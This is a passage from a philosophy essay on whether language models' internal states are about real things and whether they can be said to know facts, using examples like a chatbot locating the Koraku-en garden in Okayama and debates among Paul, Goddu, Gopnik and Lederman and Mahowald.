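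To support the first step, they imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her audience can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that she means the cricket bat. Most people would still judge her statement false, so her intention seems to have settled what "bat" meant. Saul Kripke, who helped develop the historical theory of reference, held that inheriting a word requires an intention too. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor.

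Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require speakers to be able to describe these intentions. Drawing on Evans and Davies, they say that a speaker has an implicit intention if a thought with a certain content explains what the speaker says. That standard is reasonable, but it makes the second step harder to defend, because interventions can test whether a model meets it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main evidence is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat a text is about, but this is true only of the initial vector. After attention, "bat" can have one vector in a conversation about flying mammals and another in a conversation about cricket. An experimenter could swap the two and see whether the model's output changed to match, for example from wings to a handle. If it did, the model would have a state that separates the two meanings and explains its choice of words.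 Cappelen and Dever proposed in 2021 that a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system received about that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for "Muhammad", so it might refer to the boxer when it gives some other Muhammad his credit score. The same point weakens this objection, since only the initial vector has to be the same for both men.

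They also argue that nothing in a model marks its vectors as encoding language, since a transformer could process protein data in the same way. But nerve cells use similar electrical pulses for sights and sounds, and nothing in a cell marks its pulses as one or the other. If this prevents a model's states from having content, it should also prevent a brain's states from having content.

A stronger argument is that the internal differences don't settle what the states are about. Suppose a community spoke a language with the same grammar and the same texts as English, but very different meanings. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same parameters as a model trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that training isn't sensitive to meaning. Someone who thinks content depends on history can accept the example but reject the conclusion, because on that view the two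 models' states differ in content even though they are physically identical. The two sides then disagree about whether history can give a state content without an intention, and neither has an argument the other must accept.

People still learn from models even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right. They compare a model's answer to a trail that an ant happens to leave in the sand in the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by gives the trail what they call ersatz meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. But the trail would be true only by accident, whereas a model is right about famous capitals nearly every time. The obvious explanation is that its parameters preserve something about France from the texts it was trained on. This makes the ant a poor comparison, though it leaves open whether the model means anything by its answer.

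Cappelen and Dever think sceptics start in the wrong place. Their own starting point is the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and they argue that describing how it works doesn't undermine this. They say that concluding ChatGPT is *just* a text predictor because it predicts text is like concluding that a banknote has no value because it is just woven fibres. They are right that the inference fails, but their observation won't persuade anyone who accepts Searle's argument or Block's, since both are about systems that appear to understand questions but don't.

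On balance, an assistant model's stored fact is more plausibly about Paris than about nothing. The model's internal state tracks the city across many wordings, affects what the model writes, and has persisted through training partly because the fact is true. The argument that the stored fact is only about text is strongest for models trained only to predict the next token.

### Whether the model has to read its own encoding

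The man in the Chinese room can read every rule and tell every symbol apart. He has the kind of format access that models and people lack, but he still has no idea what the stories are about. Searle says a computer's problem is that it has no interpretation of its symbols at all, not that it lacks "second-order information" about how to interpret them.

The rival theories don't require format access either, and on several of them it wouldn't even reveal the content:

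| Theory | What the content depends on | Would reading the parameters reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the state varied with during training | Not by itself |
| Selection | Why training kept the state | Not by itself |
| Inherited reference | How earlier speakers used the word | No |
| Relations between concepts | How the state interacts with other states | Yes, in principle |
| Implicit intentions | How a thought with that content leads to speech | Only in part |

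People are in the same position. A woman's thoughts about Aristotle are about a particular Greek philosopher because a chain of speakers and writers connects her to him. She couldn't trace that chain, and a brain scan wouldn't show where it began. Opacity makes it harder for researchers to find out what a model's states are about, because they have to work out what the states vary with and how the model uses them. But the states already have that content before researchers discover it.

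## A garden in Okayama and whether a tool can know

A guidebook can correctly state that a garden is in Okayama, but nobody would say the guidebook knows this. So even if a model's stored facts are about real places, something else has to distinguish the model from the book if the model is to count as knowing them. One suggestion is that the model uses what it stores to do things. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, defended a version of this in January 2026, with the example of a chatbot that says the Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama. Critics of an earlier version had already replied that a model is a tool, and that tools don't do or know anything.

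### Knowledge as information in use

Paul treats knowledge as information that guides action. Applied to the garden, her account goes roughly like this:

1. The chatbot has information about where the garden is.
2. It uses this information to answer a question, and its instrument for answering is next-token generation.
3. Information that guides the use of an instrument in this way counts as an instrumental belief.
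4. An instrumental belief is justified if it comes from proper use of the instrument, and that use is reliable.
5. The belief is true. (The garden lies behind Okayama Castle, according to MLIT's *Introduction to Okayama Korakuen Garden*, a page from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism.)

The chatbot therefore has instrumental knowledge, the minimal kind shown by reliable, successful use of an instrument. This is still justified true belief, but with undemanding versions of belief and justification. The justification is reliabilist, so internalists will object to it as they do to reliabilism in general.

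Instrumental knowledge requires information to guide action, and the guidebook does nothing with its sentences, so it doesn't have such knowledge. Gemma also seems clearly to fail this requirement in the case of the Volvo bus. It carried information that favoured "Volvo Buses" but never wrote that answer, so it didn't have instrumental knowledge of who makes the bus, at least for the purpose of naming the company.

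In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) accepts that we may attribute knowledge to chatbots because they answer so many questions correctly, but argues that they don't base their own conversational behaviour on this knowledge. Broersen also argues that more data and training won't help, because the core training technique can't connect the knowledge to the behaviour.

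Something like this does happen when a chatbot explains very well why nobody should cite a paper without checking that it exists, and then cites one that doesn't. But Broersen's view seems too strong as a claim about simple facts, because causal tracing suggests that stored information does affect what a model writes. It is more plausible if it means that the information causes the answer without being the model's *reason* for giving it. Paul's account seems to require only that the information cause the answer.

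### Why a thermostat doesn't qualify

A thermostat carries information about the temperature and reliably uses it to control the heating, but Paul denies that it has instrumental knowledge. The earlier version of the account, Yildirim and Paul's *From task structures to world models* (2023), suggests why. It attributes instrumental knowledge to a system that responds successfully to "an appropriately wide range of prompts". A thermostat has only one task, so it never has to work out what its task is. A model that predicts text well may have to infer the task from the text. For example, "TL;DR" after a long passage calls for a summary, while a sentence followed by its French equivalent suggests translation.

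This is a difference of degree. A controller that manages temperature, humidity, blinds and lighting does four things, and it isn't obvious how many more it would need to do before it knew the temperature.

It is also unclear who is using the instrument. A woman uses her eyes to find out where a garden is, and her eyes are only one part of her. But a chatbot without its next-token generator is almost nothing except a text box and some code for choosing among tokens. It is hard to see what could be using the generator apart from the person typing, and if that person is the user, the knowledge is presumably theirs. Paul could answer that a system can use one of its own processes, as people use their memories. That answer requires a division within the model between what it stores and what directs the use of it, such as the features that determine whether Claude answers or declines.

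### Balancing a ball on a box

Yildirim and Paul contrast instrumental knowledge with worldly knowledge, which draws on a world model, meaning a mental representation that keeps the causal structure of what it represents. For example, someone who understands how objects move and react to forces can work out that a ball will stay on top of a box more easily than a box on top of a ball.

They asked GPT-4 which of the two is easier to balance, and it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they asked the same question about a sphere and a cube, it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. They suggest that the model compared how plausible the two phrases sounded, which works for common phrases but less well for rare ones. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a newer model may well get both questions right. But the form of the test is still useful, because changing the words while keeping the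 situation the same should make no difference to someone thinking about the situation.

The failure also makes it unclear what instrumental knowledge is knowledge of. If GPT-4 had it for balls and boxes but not for spheres and cubes, it wasn't knowledge of a fact about balancing, since the fact was nearly the same in both cases. The same goes for a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother from his name but can't name her son from hers. Instrumental knowledge looks more like knowing how to answer a kind of question than knowing that something is true. That makes it easier to believe that models have instrumental knowledge, but it also makes such knowledge less relevant to whether they know where the garden is.

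Worldly knowledge comes in degrees, and Yildirim and Paul point out that a coarse version is good enough for most tasks. This is also true of people. A man who has read that the garden is in Okayama but couldn't find Okayama on a map could still answer a quiz question about it, and most people would say he knew the answer. His world model of western Japan may be no better than the chatbot's, so the distinction can't simply be between how models know things and how people do.

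### The map and the traffic light

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply to Yildirim and Paul that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic, because knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. The tools aren't ignorant either, because they aren't the kind of thing that could know anything.

Unlike a map, which needs a reader to work out the route, a chatbot works out the answer itself. But this is only weak evidence that the chatbot knows the answer, because a pocket calculator also works out its own answers, and few people think it knows arithmetic.

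Goddu and colleagues also argue that prediction alone can never amount to causal understanding. They imagine someone watching coloured lights on a wall turn green, yellow, red, and then repeat. She can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it.

Probability theory has a notation for what she is missing. Let X be "the wall is red" and Y be "the traffic light turns green next". After watching for long enough, she can tell that P(Y | X) is close to 1. But suppose someone makes the wall red by shining a torch at it at a random moment. The torch doesn't affect the traffic light, so if the light's three colours last equally long, the probability that it turns green next is only 1/3. This probability is written P(Y | do(X)), and she can't work it out from what she has seen.

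The example works because nobody interferes with the lights while she watches. If the record included some evenings when someone used a torch, predicting it well would require getting P(Y | do(X)) roughly right. Texts are full of reports of what people did and what happened next, such as "I unplugged the router, waited a minute, and the connection came back", so a system trained on them can learn about the effects of actions it has never taken.

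Goddu and colleagues can reply that this still isn't understanding what it is to *make* something happen. They cite evidence that children develop the idea of a cause from experiencing goal-directed actions. But those actions include other people's as well as the child's own, so even on their view, some of the learning comes from observation. In any case, a model's failure to understand causes wouldn't show that it doesn't know where a garden is, since a visitor can know that with no idea of what would move it.

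Goddu and colleagues' third objection is that models "perform our tasks" rather than any of their own, and that their answers are true and relevant only by our standards. They add that, strictly speaking, models don't do anything at all. If that is right, a model has no actions for the information about the garden to guide.

### How much of this Paul can answer

Yildirim and Paul answer the charge that prediction isn't understanding by separating instrumental knowledge from worldly knowledge. They define instrumental knowledge by what a system can do, so a system can have it with little or no causal understanding. They treat whether it can also acquire worldly knowledge as a question for experiments. They admit that believing it can takes "a leap of faith", but they think the Othello results make that leap look realistic, at least for small worlds.

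Paul's 2026 version denies, despite the Othello results, that language models have world models. It therefore no longer suggests that prediction leads to causal knowledge, which answers the objection about causes.

Goddu and colleagues object to the term "instrumental" because psychologists use it for what an animal learns about the results of its own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Paul's newer account partly meets this objection by mentioning action. But saying "Okayama" is a very minimal action, and the chatbot usually receives no reward or information about the result.

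The objection about tasks remains. Paul says the chatbot uses information to guide what it does, but Goddu and colleagues deny that it does anything. Calling next-token generation an instrument doesn't settle this, because the instrument could be someone else's rather than the chatbot's.

Paul may also be changing what "knowledge" means rather than describing knowledge. Yildirim and Paul are fairly open about wanting change. They describe the present as a "Kuhnian moment", a revolution in the basic concept of knowledge. There is nothing wrong with that, and physicists were right to change what they meant by "atom" when atoms turned out to have parts. But if instrumental knowledge just *is* reliable success with an instrument, hardly anyone who has used a chatbot will deny that it has some, and the conclusion doesn't answer the sceptic, who denied something else.

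The new term is worth having if it groups cases that share something important. It distinguishes a chatbot that is reliably right about gardens from one that guessed correctly once, and from the guidebook. But it probably puts the chatbot closer to Feldman's thermometer than to a gardener in Okayama. Paul describes something real, but it is among the weakest things people call knowledge, and the word makes it sound stronger.

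### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik develops the tool objection further. She sees language models as a "cultural technology" like writing or the library. A library passes on only what people have already found out. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, compare models with children who copy every detail of an adult's actions, including steps that make no difference to the result. This kind of copying is good for passing on skills, but doesn't require understanding why they work. They argue that models do much the same with text, and that their training, unlike perception, isn't designed for seeking the truth.

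Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether this view can explain what models write. On the library view, a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, so its words can have only derivative meaning, inherited from human writers. For example, if a page about Shakespeare blows out of a book and into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, though nobody meant to make it.

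But models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald answer with a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another chosen at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it means something, because the program copied a meaningful name and preserved the structure of a meaningful sentence. Preserving grammar isn't always enough, since a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald therefore require that a model's output be intelligible *because* the text it learned from was intelligible. Modern models seem to meet this requirement, since they nearly always write intelligible text and would presumably write gibberish if trained on it.

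So far this favours the library, but names that a model invents pose a difficulty. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. If nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, the name can't have inherited this reference from the training texts.

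A defender of the library view needs to find some human intention for the name to borrow its reference from. Lederman and Mahowald consider four:

| Whose intention | Their reply |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers in training | Models without this training probably write meaningful text too |
| The model's creators | Two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and its words would mean the same |
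| The user who wrote the prompt | A program could produce the same prompt by chance, and the name would still refer |
| The reader | Readers can also make sense of marks left by the wind, which mean nothing |

They think the last is the most promising for the library view. The second also deserves more credit than they give it. Hospitals use software that replaces patients' names with codes, and "Patient 4417" plainly refers to a particular patient although the software has no intentions. The hospital's purpose seems to be enough for that. A chatbot's makers have a much vaguer purpose, but they do intend it to follow instructions like this one.

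It is also less clear than it looks that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Louis de Saint-Just sat on the same committee and died on the guillotine the same day. If GPT-4 had selected Robespierre before it began writing, the name referred to him. If it only wrote one plausible detail after another, the name may not have referred to anyone until a reader guessed. An experimenter could test this by stopping the model after its first sentence and asking it many times, from that same point, who the person is. Consistent answers would suggest the model had already selected someone, while a mixture of Robespierre, Danton and Saint-Just would suggest it hadn't, leaving much less for the library view to explain.

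### What the invented names show

Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation of such cases is that the model intends the name to stand for someone. According to interpretationism, a view they take from Daniel Dennett and others, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. On this view, someone buying a coffee counts as having beliefs and desires, because an explanation in terms of the buyer's cells would be enormously more complicated and hardly more accurate. A falling apple doesn't count as wanting to fall, because gravity explains the fall just as simply and predicts more.

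Lederman and Mahowald claim only that interpretationism might be true, and that anyone who thinks so should become more confident that models have beliefs. How much more depends on the probabilities she starts with. Suppose she gives interpretationism a 30% chance. If it is true, the invented names raise the probability that models have beliefs from 40% to 70%, and if it is false, that probability stays at 10%. Her overall probability then rises from 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19% to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 28%, so she should still think it more likely that models have no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald also assume that models can reliably do such tasks, which they didn't systematically test.

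Cappelen and Dever go much further. They assume that mental states form a connected network, and infer from ChatGPT's ability to answer questions that it is a complete cognitive agent. But someone who is sure that ChatGPT has no goals can use the same assumption to conclude that it doesn't really answer questions.

A librarian, unlike a library, can also tell you things. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present models can't make assertions, because asserting something in the full sense requires the ability to care about getting things right for the listener. Almotahari calls this discursive respect and thinks models lack it, because if they had it, we would owe them respect in return, and we don't. Models might instead be indicators, like reliable clocks. People can learn the time from a clock even though it doesn't tell them the time in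 the way a friend does.

Inferring what a model is capable of from what we owe it is risky, because anyone who thinks models have this attitude will probably also think we owe them something. Even if the argument works, it applies only to telling, not to knowing. A dog can know where its bowl is without being able to assert anything, and a friend may know where the garden is without caring whether you find it.

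### Agents that carry out a plan

Goddu and colleagues were writing about chatbots that answered prompts. By 2026, people were also using models as agents. An agent receives a goal and works in a loop, sometimes for hours. It takes a step, such as searching a website or running code, reads the result, and chooses the next step.

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a visit to Koraku-en. Tokyo also has a garden called Koishikawa Korakuen, near a station called Korakuen. An agent that has stored the right fact will look for trains to Okayama and ignore the station in Tokyo. If the trains are full, it may try another day or look at flights. The information now guides a series of actions whose results the agent can observe, which is much closer to what psychologists mean by "instrumental". The claim that the system doesn't do anything is no longer convincing, unless "do" already means acting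 as a person does.

But the task is still ours. The agent doesn't want anything from the garden, and would have taken just as much trouble over a garden in Tokyo. So this part of the objection applies to agents too, and how strong it is depends on what it takes to have a task of one's own.

Where the goal came from can't be what matters. A sheepdog herds because farmers bred and trained it to, and people owe many of their desires to evolution and their parents. Nor can it matter that someone else benefits, or a hired guide wouldn't know the way. A better criterion is whether the goal belongs to the system in the sense that it persists and shapes what the system does beyond the current instruction. Experiments could look for this:

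| Experiment | Evidence of a goal of its own | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction | The system keeps pursuing the goal | It is continuing a pattern in the earlier text |
| Give an instruction that conflicts with the goal | It does the new task less well for the sake of the goal | It misunderstood the instruction |
| Alter an internal state that seems to encode the goal | Its choices change in many unrelated tasks | The change simply pushes it towards certain words |

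An agent that stops once it has booked the trip gives no evidence of a goal of its own. But developers train assistants to have some lasting tendencies, such as refusing to help with certain crimes whatever the user says. Such a tendency could pass all three tests, particularly if researchers found one internal state behind it.

Goddu and colleagues would probably not accept this criterion. They connect human learning with the differences that people need and want to make in their lives as "social, biological organisms". If having tasks of one's own requires needs of that kind, then no experiment on a model's behaviour could show that it has such tasks, and the claim that models know nothing follows from their not being alive. This view needs an argument that knowing requires being alive. The examples of the map and the abacus don't show this, because those objects also lack nearly everything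 else that a knower might need.

Knowing a simple fact probably doesn't require having goals of one's own. Suppose two agents have identical information about Japan. One only does what users ask, while the other also has a lasting aim of its own, to see as many gardens as possible through webcams. Both book the right train to Okayama, for the same internal reasons. It would be very strange if only the second knew where the garden was, because its extra aim has nothing to do with how it got the location right. The second agent might care about the garden and about whether its beliefs about gardens are true. Those are good reasons to treat it differently from a tool, but not to think it knows more geography.
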